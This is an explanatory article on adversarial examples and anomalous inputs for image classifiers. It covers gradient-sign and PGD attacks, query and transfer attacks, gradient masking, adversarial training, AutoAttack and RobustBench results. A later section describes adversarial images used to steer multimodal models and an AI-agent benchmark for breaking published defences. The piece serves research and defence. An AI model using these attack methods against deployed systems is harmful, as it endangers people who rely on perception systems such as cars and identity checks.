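# Adversarial examples, anomalous inputs and verified robustness in neural perception

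## What are adversarial and anomalous inputs?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning system gives a wrong output although the right answer has not changed. An anomalous input, also called an out-of-distribution input, is one unlike the data from which the system learned, whether it arose by chance or somebody made it. Both can cause errors in neural networks that interpret images, such as those that read road signs for a car or check a face against an identity document. A network can score very well on ordinary photographs and still label a panda a gibbon after a change that no person can see, or label television static a motorcycle with near-total confidence. Researchers study these failures by attacking networks to find inputs that cause errors, and by trying to prove mathematically that no input within a stated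 set can cause one.

### The classifier as a function

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format used in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 brightness values. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has three values per pixel, or 196,608 in all. Each value is normally a whole number from 0 to 255, because digital images commonly use 8 bits per value. Software often divides these values by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1.

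A classifier is a function f that takes such a list x and returns K numbers, f₁(x) to f_K(x), one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. In a neural network, the function consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing every negative number with zero. A final step, softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. People call the largest of these the network's "confidence", which is misleading because softmax does not guarantee that the network is right on 99% of the inputs to which it assigns 99% confidence.

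Training data are images paired with their correct labels, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the scores fit those labels. Developers then measure accuracy on test data, which come from the same source but were not used in training. Networks can do very well on this measure. For example, a small digit classifier that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) examined in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* misclassified only 0.94% of test digits.

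The decision boundary between the labels "3" and "7" is the set of images for which a network's scores for those labels tie for highest. The margin of an image is the gap between its highest score and the next highest. For example, a toy classifier for two-pixel images might have two classes, "left brighter" and "right brighter", whose scores are the values of the left and right pixels. It labels the image (0.6, 0.5) "left brighter" with a margin of 0.1, and its decision boundary consists of all images whose two pixels are equally bright.

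### Measuring a small change

How far is that image from the boundary? The answer depends on the ruler. If x′ is the changed image and δ = x′ − x is the change, the two usual rulers are

- the L∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single value;
- the L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.

Darkening the left pixel by 0.05 and brightening the right one by 0.05 makes the toy scores tie. That change has size 0.05 under L∞ and about 0.071 under L2. The ε-ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it, which for two pixels is a disc under L2 and a square under L∞. The toy prediction is constant on the L∞ ball with ε = 0.04 but changes within the one with ε = 0.06. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) define a network as locally robust at x if every x′ in the ball gets the correct label. They call the distance from x to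 the decision boundary the maximal safe radius, which in the toy case is 0.05 under L∞.

A typical limit for colour images is ε = 8/255 under L∞. Each value may move up or down by at most eight of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range, so a mid-grey of 128 may become anything from 120 to 136. All the values may change at once and independently, which allows too many images to check one by one. Even a 28 by 28 grey image with no pixels close to pure black or white has 17⁷⁸⁴ such versions in whole steps, a number with 965 digits.

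The corners of this ball lie at an L2 distance of 0.88 from the original for a digit image and 13.9 for the 256 by 256 photograph. A claim of robustness that gives ε without the norm is therefore close to useless. Both norms are also crude measures of how different two images look to a person. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it changes some values along a sharp black-and-white edge by the full 255, which puts the shifted picture far outside the 8/255 ball.

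Changing an image can change its true class, which complicates the definition of an adversarial example. If ε is large enough, the ball of radius ε around a "3" contains real sevens, and a network that labels those "7" is correct. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes three definitions. Here f(x) is the predicted class of the original image x, c(x) is its true class, and x′ is the changed image. A "prediction change" example requires only f(x′) ≠ f(x). An "error region" example requires f(x′) ≠ c(x′), an error on the changed image. A "corrupted instance" example requires f(x′) ≠ c(x), which even a perfect classifier can meet if the true class changes. The three definitions coincide if the network labels the original correctly and the change preserves the true class. Most of the field assumes both, which is usually safe for small ε.

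### From spam filters to the panda

The idea of adversarial examples is older than the term. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues trace it to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on simple spam filters in 2004. They credit two groups with independently finding an effective general method in 2013. The method computes the gradient, which measures how the classifier's output responds to a tiny change in each input value, and uses it to choose how to change the input.

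*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) came from computer security and studied evasion, in which the attacker manipulates inputs to the finished system but leaves the training data alone. Tampering with the training data is called poisoning. The main case was a detector that looked for malicious PDF files by counting keywords. The attacker could easily add keywords but could not safely remove any, since removal tends to corrupt the file. Against a linear classifier, which multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results, adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade detection. Biggio and colleagues also altered an image of a handwritten "3" until a classifier labelled it "7". The plain attack produced an image that barely resembled a seven. When they added a term that pulled the attack towards genuine sevens,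 the final image looked like a mixture of both digits, so it is not obvious that "3" was still the right answer.

The other group worked on deep networks and introduced the term "adversarial examples". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the change r with the smallest L2 norm that would make the network f output f(x + r) = l while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximation, which still found a visually near-identical adversarial example for every sample they tried on every network they studied. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled every photograph in one set "ostrich" after an average distortion of 0.0065, which is less than two levels on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Many of the adversarial examples also fooled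 networks that the group had trained separately.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published the most famous illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that a network called GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and added a faint pattern that looks like coloured static. The network labelled the pattern alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. It labelled the combined image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though to a person it looks like the same panda.

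The pattern added to the panda image changed the input values by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, which corresponds to one step of an 8-bit image. In a later article, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow explained that the change applies to the 32-bit numbers inside the computer and is too small to alter the 8-bit picture used for publication. Saving the altered panda as an ordinary image file would therefore undo the attack, whereas a change of 8/255, or eight steps, would survive. The panda is good evidence about the function that the network computes, but rather weak evidence about what an attacker could do with a printed photograph.

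### Near or far, by accident or on purpose

Anomalous inputs involve a second kind of distance, the distance from the training data as a whole. *COOkeD* (2025) distinguishes two ways new data can differ from training data. In a semantic shift, classes appear that were not in the training data. In a covariate shift, the classes are familiar but look different because of lighting, style or image quality. *COOkeD* reserves "out-of-distribution" for semantic shifts, arguing that a classifier should be able to handle a known object in unfamiliar lighting. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats both shifts as important, and its example of a covariate shift is a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The wider sense, which includes both shifts, is more useful for safety because a car that misreads a dark street can crash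 whichever kind of shift caused the error.

Crossing distance with intent gives four cases.

| | By accident | On purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Near the training data** | a photograph that slides sideways by one pixel | the panda with its added pattern |
| **Far from the training data** | a street at night, for a network trained on daytime images | static that someone has tuned until a network labels it a lion |

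The sliding photograph comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich built sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image drifts, tilts or brightens by tiny amounts, and counted how often the predicted class changed from one frame to the next. The networks were surprisingly unstable, even though nobody had chosen the changes to cause errors. A companion test applied fog, snow, motion blur and low-light sensor noise at five levels of severity. Nearness to the training data is a matter of degree, and at the upper levels the images are no longer very close to anything in the training set.

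The most extreme anomalous inputs look like static. Nguyen and colleagues started with random pixels, mutated them repeatedly, and kept the changes that raised a network's score for some class. In fewer than 50 rounds, this produced noise-like images that the digit classifier with the 0.94% error rate labelled as particular digits with at least 99.99% confidence. The method was less effective against a classifier for ImageNet, the standard photograph collection. After 20,000 rounds, it reached 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes. A variant that favours regular patterns did much better, with a median confidence of 88% across all the classes.

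The network should have kept its original label for the doctored panda, but none of the available classes is correct for static, so the only good response to such "fooling images" is low confidence or a refusal to classify. This failure is easy to produce. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed a digit network random noise, with no tuning, it gave some digit a probability above one half on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8%.

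The two categories overlap, because adversarial examples are themselves anomalous in the sense of being improbable. The altered panda image counts as near because its pixel values are close to those of a real photograph, but patterns like the one added to it almost never occur naturally. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits.

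### What the attacker knows and wants

Any claim that a system is safe against deliberately crafted inputs needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and is allowed to change. Biggio and colleagues set out all three in 2013. The ε-ball specifies only what the attacker is allowed to change.

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the network, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be the scores for every class or, in the harder version, just the final label. A grey-box attacker falls between the two and might know a network's design but not its weights. Black-box attacks can still be effective. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute network, attack that, and use the resulting inputs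 against the real target. Biggio and colleagues built a substitute from only 100 files, and their attack evaded the PDF detectors almost as often as one with full knowledge. Researchers mostly test against white-box attackers, even where such knowledge is unrealistic, because a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance can fail once the attacker learns more about the network.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, f(x′) ≠ y, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance. For example, an attacker who wants a car to misread a stop sign in any way needs only an untargeted attack, but making the car read it as a speed limit sign requires a targeted one. The security literature sometimes calls these "error-generic" and "error-specific" attacks, as in *Wild Patterns* (2017). Untargeted attacks are usually easier because, as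 *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains, they only have to lower the score of the correct class, whereas a targeted attack has to raise the score of one specific wrong class. Every successful targeted attack also produces a wrong label, so ruling out untargeted attacks on an image also rules out targeted ones.

Testing a network, whether on ordinary test data or under attack, can find inputs on which it fails, but passing the tests shows only that it handles the inputs tried. Verification can prove that no input in a stated set changes the prediction, even when the set is infinite. The proof holds no matter how much an attacker knows, as long as the attacker's inputs stay within that set.

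## How are adversarial examples found, and do trained defences stop them?

Most attacks on image classifiers use the same mathematics as training. Training measures a network's error with a loss function L, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. It then computes how L changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce L. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes how L changes with each pixel value, and adjusts the pixels to increase L.

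### One step along the gradient

Let g be the gradient of the loss at an image x, which lists the slope of L in each of the n input values. For a small enough change δ, the loss is close to a linear function:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ

Suppose the attacker may change each value by at most ε. Each term in the sum depends on only one value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. The largest possible gᵢδᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, which requires raising value i by ε if its slope is positive and lowering it by ε if its slope is negative. Under the linear approximation, the best change is therefore

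δ = ε · sign(g)

and it increases the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method and used it to make the pattern in the panda image. It is cheap, since computing the gradient takes one pass forwards through the network and one pass back.

Tiny changes can have large effects because their contributions add up over all n input values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values. Consider a linear score whose weights all have size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and suppose each value changes by one step, or 1/255. If the changes all follow the signs of their weights, or all oppose them, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about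 0.015. The aligned change therefore moves the score about 388 times as far as a typical random one, although both have the same size under L∞ and L2. If the score is the log-odds of the correct class and the classifier starts out 95% confident, an aligned change that lowers the score reduces its confidence to about 5%, while a typical random change shifts it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

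Random noise is therefore a poor test of robustness and a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an ordinary digit classifier using the gradient-sign method with ε = 0.25, and it misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. When they trained the same kind of network on images with random noise of that size, it still misclassified 86.2% of gradient-sign images.

The gradient-sign method is exact for a linear classifier. It raised the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for threes and sevens from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network it is an approximation, and not always a good one. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they behave linearly within small regions of the input space and change slope at the borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its gradient-sign counterpart generally lie in different regions, and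 that the network changes slope more often along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. The gradient at the starting point can therefore become inaccurate well before the attack reaches the edge of the ε-ball.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by recomputing the gradient at each step. For an L∞ limit of ε, it works as follows.

1. Start with a random change δ in which no value exceeds ε in size.
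2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add α · sign(g) to δ, where α is a small step size.
4. Project δ back into the allowed set by cutting any value beyond +ε or −ε back to that limit, and keep all pixel values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

For example, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel value 7 levels above the original with a positive slope would rise to 9 levels above it, and the projection cuts this back to 8. PGD is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. It can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss, so attackers often run it from several random starting points, but no number of restarts guarantees finding the image with the highest loss in the ball.

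### Training on attacked images

The obvious response is to train the network on the attacked images with their correct labels. Adversarial training aims to solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, (x, y) is a training image with its label, and S is the perturbation set. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. In practice, the training procedure attacks each batch of images with a few steps of PGD, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the results, and attacks the next batch using the new weights.

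In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used a one-step version of adversarial training, with equal parts attacked and ordinary images. It cut their digit network's error on gradient-sign images from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network was still 81.4% confident on average when it was wrong. Stronger attacks with several steps followed, and in 2017 Madry and colleagues trained on one of them, PGD, which became the standard method. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe most defences as best responses to particular attacks, which an attacker can defeat by finding one route that the defence does not cover.

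*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that adversarial training with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation per iteration as standard training. Adversarial training also doesn't prove that the network is robust. The formula uses the maximum over the whole perturbation set, but PGD supplies only the worst point it finds, so training may miss worse ones.

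### Attacks that need no gradient

An attacker who cannot see a network's weights can attack a substitute network instead, as with the PDF detectors. Goodfellow and colleagues measured how well adversarial examples transfer between an ordinary digit network and an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the images made to fool the ordinary network, which in turn misclassified 40.9% of the images made to fool the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training helped but did not remove the weaknesses the two networks shared.

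Query attacks work directly on the target model. The attacker submits an altered image, looks at the output, keeps the alteration if it lowered the score of the correct class, and tries another. The well-known Square Attack alters randomly placed square patches. Query attacks are usually less efficient than attacks that follow a gradient, but they still work when the gradient is useless, which makes them important for testing defences.

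### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A failed attack is ambiguous, because either no adversarial example exists or the attack missed it.

A defence that rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image looks excellent against PGD, even though it leaves adversarial examples in place. Small changes to most values have no effect after rounding, so the slope of the loss is zero almost everywhere and PGD fails because it has no direction to follow. However, 0.549 rounds to 0.5 and 0.551 rounds to 0.6, so a change of 0.002 can become a change of 0.1 by the time it reaches the network. An attacker can look for these adversarial examples with a query attack or by substituting a smooth function for the rounding when computing gradients.

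Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, name it as the most common reason for incorrect claims of robustness. They also list broken defences: Carlini and Wagner broke ten in a single paper in 2017; Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke eight in 2018, in the paper that made "obfuscated gradients" a standard term; Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen in 2020; and Croce and colleagues broke nine in 2022. In all, later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Breaking a single defence no longer counts as a research contribution, so published attack papers tend to break many at once.

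Most of these defences had passed their inventors' own tests. The inventors had typically run standard attacks that were badly suited to the defence, and few people try as hard to break their own work as an attacker would. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a guide to raise the standard of evaluation. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises the guide as recommending that evaluators design adaptive attacks (ones that target the particular defence), use several different kinds of attack, and check that each has run long enough to converge.

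### A standard test

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill and time, and the results are hard to compare. In 2020 Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third searches for the smallest change that moves an input across the decision boundary, and the fourth is Square Attack.

The two PGD versions use different losses. If a developer multiplies all of a network's scores by 1,000, every prediction stays the same, but the softmax probabilities get so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy can round to zero. One version therefore uses a loss that divides one gap between scores by another, which cancels the factor of 1,000.

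An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose a network classifies 100 images correctly, one attack breaks 40 of them, another breaks 35, and 20 of the broken images are common to both. The attacks have then broken 55 images between them, and the empirical robust accuracy is 45%, although either attack alone would have suggested 60% or more. Adding attacks can only lower the figure, so it is always an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. (Certified accuracy approaches the true figure from below.)

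Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 defended models. The models' published robustness figures were often more than ten percentage points too high, according to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field. AutoAttack also became the test used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares many kinds of image classifier, uses a weaker test for its main results because AutoAttack reduced nearly every network without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy.

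The weakness of a fixed test is that a defence can happen to disrupt those four attacks and no others. RobustBench still uses one to keep results comparable, and it restricts the kinds of model it admits. It also records the lowest accuracy to which any known attack has reduced each model, and ranks models by it.

### How robust are the best networks?

The most studied test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as "frog" and "truck". The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The table gives some of RobustBench's results, as percentages of test images classified correctly. Two of the defences listed alter the network's internal calculations. K-winners-take-all keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, and MeanSparse flattens small variations in a trained network's internal signals.

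| Model | No attack | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| K-winners-take-all, 2020 | 79.28 | 18.50 | 7.40 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| The same model with MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |

Adversarial training works, in that it has raised robust accuracy from 0% to nearly 75%. Most of the successful entries on the leaderboard use some form of it. Other defences have done much worse, and four published in 2020 or earlier score between 0% and 1.35%.

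In the last row, MeanSparse appears to improve the model's accuracy by about 1.6 points under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to get around the flattening reduces it to 73.10%, slightly below the model without MeanSparse. RobustBench therefore ranks the plain model first, while *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks by AutoAttack alone and puts MeanSparse first. RobustBench's ranking is the better guide because an attacker can use whichever attack works best. The plain model was still first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the rankings in June 2026.

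On ImageNet, the standard limit is 4/255, half as large. The top leaderboard entry in Bunzel's July 2026 survey, another MeanSparse model, has a robust accuracy of 62.12%. Outside the leaderboard, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% under AutoAttack in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 11.4 points above the record at the time. Their network had a billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion images from the web. To reduce the computation needed, they did most of the training on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then finished briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack.

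Making these networks robust also makes them less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with undefended ones. The best undefended network gets 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images right, about six points more than the most robust models. On ImageNet the figures are 91.0% and 78.8%. Some of the difference is due to better designs among the undefended networks, but when Bunzel compared networks of the same or similar design, the robust ones were still less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The gap is larger on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The best undefended network there gets 96.1% of ordinary images right, while the most robust model gets 75.1% right, and only 44.8% under attack.

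All these figures also depend on the threat model. Wang and colleagues trained their networks against L∞ changes and also found large gains against L2 changes. But *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths in which the worst-case results were below random guessing.

### Would more computing power solve it?

Bartoldson and colleagues built their CIFAR-10 model as part of an attempt to find out. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images, and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

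L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but the constant E remains. All the constants come from the fit, and B and E depend on the quality of the artificial images. The formula showed that earlier record-holders had used networks too large for the amount of training data. Correcting this and using more computing power raised the record by about three points to 73.71%.

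The formula also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance with these methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. This estimate is an extrapolation across many orders of magnitude, and a better training method could make it obsolete.

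Their explanation for the ceiling is that some attacked images no longer look like their labelled class. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network, and could not reliably recognise the labelled class in 727 of them. Some showed nothing clear, while others looked like a different animal or vehicle, and most of the people chose the same class as the network. The usual assumption that a small change preserves the true class therefore fails for about 7% of the test set at 8/255. If people correctly classified every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

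Three people from the same team are a very small sample, and nobody had designed the images to fool them. Even so, 100% looks like the wrong target for this benchmark. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, still a gap of 17 points. Progress on the leaderboard has been slow since then, and Bunzel found no model there newer than 2024.

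### Multimodal models and automated attackers

Large multimodal models take images and text together and respond with text or by operating software. An attacker who can compute gradients through their image-processing part can use the same methods against them, but may aim for a particular sentence or action instead of a wrong label. Researchers were already using adversarial images to control the output of such models in 2023. *Auto-ART* describes more recent work that found systematic weaknesses in how multimodal agents connect words to parts of an image and how they use tools. Defending these models with adversarial training would take a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues' network needed more than 10²¹ operations to become moderately robust on images of 32 by 32 pixels, and they suggest that making much larger general-purpose models robust may be impractical or even impossible.

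Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure whether an AI agent could break published defences without human help. It contains 51 implementations from real research code and 24 that teachers had rewritten as clean exercises. The agent had to alter 1,000 images within a fixed limit, and succeeded if it cut the defended network's accuracy to less than half its normal level. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. With its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences.

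The newer model failed on some defences at each stage of a normal attack. Of the 51 real defences, it ran 31 in a suitable form and computed gradients through 22. It got a one-step attack working on 13 and a multi-step attack on 11. It never found a way around masked gradients. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

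Those results date from March 2025, and agents have improved so much since then that 21% is best treated as a lower bound. The attempts already cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so a developer can afford to run many of them before publishing a claim of robustness, as can an attacker afterwards.

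## Why is this a different failure from ordinary misclassification?

Every classifier makes mistakes, and an adversarial example is one of them. Whether it needs separate treatment depends on what one wants to measure. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the term "error set", written E, for all the inputs that a network gets wrong. Test error is the probability that an ordinary image x falls inside E. Adversarial vulnerability is the probability that some member of E lies within distance ε of x:

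test error = P(x ∈ E)

adversarial vulnerability = P(d(x, E) ≤ ε)

Here d(x, E) is the distance from x to the nearest error. The second probability is at least as large as the first and can be far larger. A sheet of paper ruled with parallel lines 10 mm apart, each a thousandth of a millimetre wide, shows how. If the ink is the error set, a random point lands on ink one time in 10,000, yet every point between two lines is within about 5 mm of ink. Adversarial changes to images are similar. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes them as fairly easy to compute but rarely met by chance unless they are large.

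### What an attacker does to a failure rate

A conventional reliability estimate multiplies a failure rate by the number of uses. If a service that checks faces against identity documents wrongly accepts one uploaded image in a million and handles 100,000 a day, it should make about one such mistake every ten days. This estimate assumes that the uploads resemble the test data. But an attacker may be able to search for an image that the service wrongly accepts, and the difficulty of that search has little to do with how rare such images are. Once they find one, they can upload the same file every day, and it will normally work each time on every copy of the same network.

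Engineers often deal with an unreliable component by adding a second one. If two networks each misclassify 1% of images, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.01%. Errors on adversarial examples are not independent, because these examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools another. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) trained a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10 and used PGD to alter test images so that the network would give chosen wrong labels. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time, and 52.1% of the attacks also made a freshly trained ResNet18 give the same wrong label. With an L2 limit of 2.5, the transfer rate was 82.5%.

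Those networks shared a design and a training set, which helps the attacker. But in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked ten networks of several designs at once, then tested the images on two other networks, one of them adversarially trained. The attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, though the changes were large, at 32 or 40 of the 255 brightness steps.

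Ordinary mistakes aren't fully independent either, since networks trained on the same images tend to misclassify the same ones. An engineer can estimate this overlap from test data, and the estimate holds as long as future inputs resemble that data, but it can't be used to predict the overlap under attack.

### The case that nothing unusual is going on

Ford and colleagues accept that these attacks work but deny that they need a special explanation. They argue that a network can handle most random noise and still fail after a tiny, chosen change because, in a space with many dimensions, even rare errors on noisy images imply an error very close to the original image.

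The argument is exact for a flat decision boundary. Let x₀ be a correctly classified image at distance d from the boundary, and suppose everything beyond the boundary is an error. Now add Gaussian noise, an independent random amount with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, no matter how many values the image has. The noisy image is an error if this number exceeds d. Writing Φ(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t, the error rate in noise is

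μ = 1 − Φ(d/σ) = Φ(−d/σ)

and solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

The number of dimensions, n, does not appear in this formula, but it does affect the length of the noise, which is typically about σ√n because all n values change at random. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528. With σ = 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps, the noise typically has an L2 length of 38.8. The table shows how close the nearest error must be at three error rates.

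| Error rate in noise (μ) | Distance to nearest error (d) | Noise length divided by d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 167 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 65 |

A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the image, moves each value by about 0.15 of one brightness step. At an error rate of one in a billion, the length is 0.60, which still moves each value by less than half a step. A developer who tested a million noisy copies of the image at that error rate would almost certainly see no errors, even though an adversarial example exists at that distance.

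### When the boundary is not flat

The boundary of a real network can bend, or break up into separate islands. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers every possible shape. Its older relative in plane geometry concerns fencing: of all fields with a given area, a circular one needs the least fence. In the Gaussian version, take any error set E that contains a fraction μ of the noisy images, with μ below one half, and thicken it by adding every point within distance r. The thickened set contains at least this fraction of the noisy images:

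Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ)

A half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary, reaches this minimum exactly. When r equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the distance d from before, the expression becomes Φ(0), which is one half. At least half of the noisy images therefore lie within d of an error, so the median distance is at most d. No other shape with the same error rate can keep a typical noisy image farther from errors than a flat boundary does.

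But the theorem is about distances from the noisy images, and attacks normally start from the clean one. Suppose a network with 150,528 inputs misclassified exactly those images more than 38.96 away from the clean image x₀. It would misclassify about 1% of noisy images with σ = 0.1, and a typical noisy image would be only 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image would be 38.96 from one. Nobody expects a real network to have such a boundary, but only experiments can rule it out.

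Ford and colleagues tested five networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then compared the distance to the nearest error predicted by the flat-boundary formula with the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. The two distances were close for most images. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the formula used the rate at which noise produced the label "miniature poodle" to predict a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could use any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so an estimate based on one wrong class can miss a much closer boundary with another.

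They also found cases in which one kind of robustness did not bring the other. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit network resisted small L∞ changes very well, but its accuracy under "pepper" noise was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary network. It seemed to have learned to turn greys into black or white, which violates the assumption of a flat boundary. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training helped with noise and most kinds of blur, but under the most severe contrast change it reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

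I expect such results to show at most a partial link, but even that is useful. Several defences that merely masked gradients did not improve performance in Gaussian noise, so a quick noise test could have exposed them.

### Straight lines and many dimensions

Ford and colleagues take the errors in noise as given, so they don't explain why networks make them or why separately trained networks make so many of the same ones.

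The oldest current explanation, from Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, is that networks behave almost linearly near an image, so many tiny changes add up. The nearly flat boundaries that Ford and colleagues found fit this well. But a linear classifier can be very robust if its weights suit the task. Nakkiran built an artificial task in which each image is either all black or all white, with a little random variation in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values running from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, before it started to memorise the wrong labels. Linearity helps an attacker exploit a sensitive direction, but it does not explain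 why the network is sensitive there.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) attribute adversarial examples to the number of dimensions. For a simple artificial dataset, they proved that any model's error rate limits how far inputs can be, on average, from the nearest error. Proofs of this kind need an exact description of the data, which nobody has for photographs. The number of dimensions also can't be the full explanation, because adversarial training makes networks more robust without changing it. It also doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since two networks could each have errors close to every image but in different directions.

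### Patterns that people do not see

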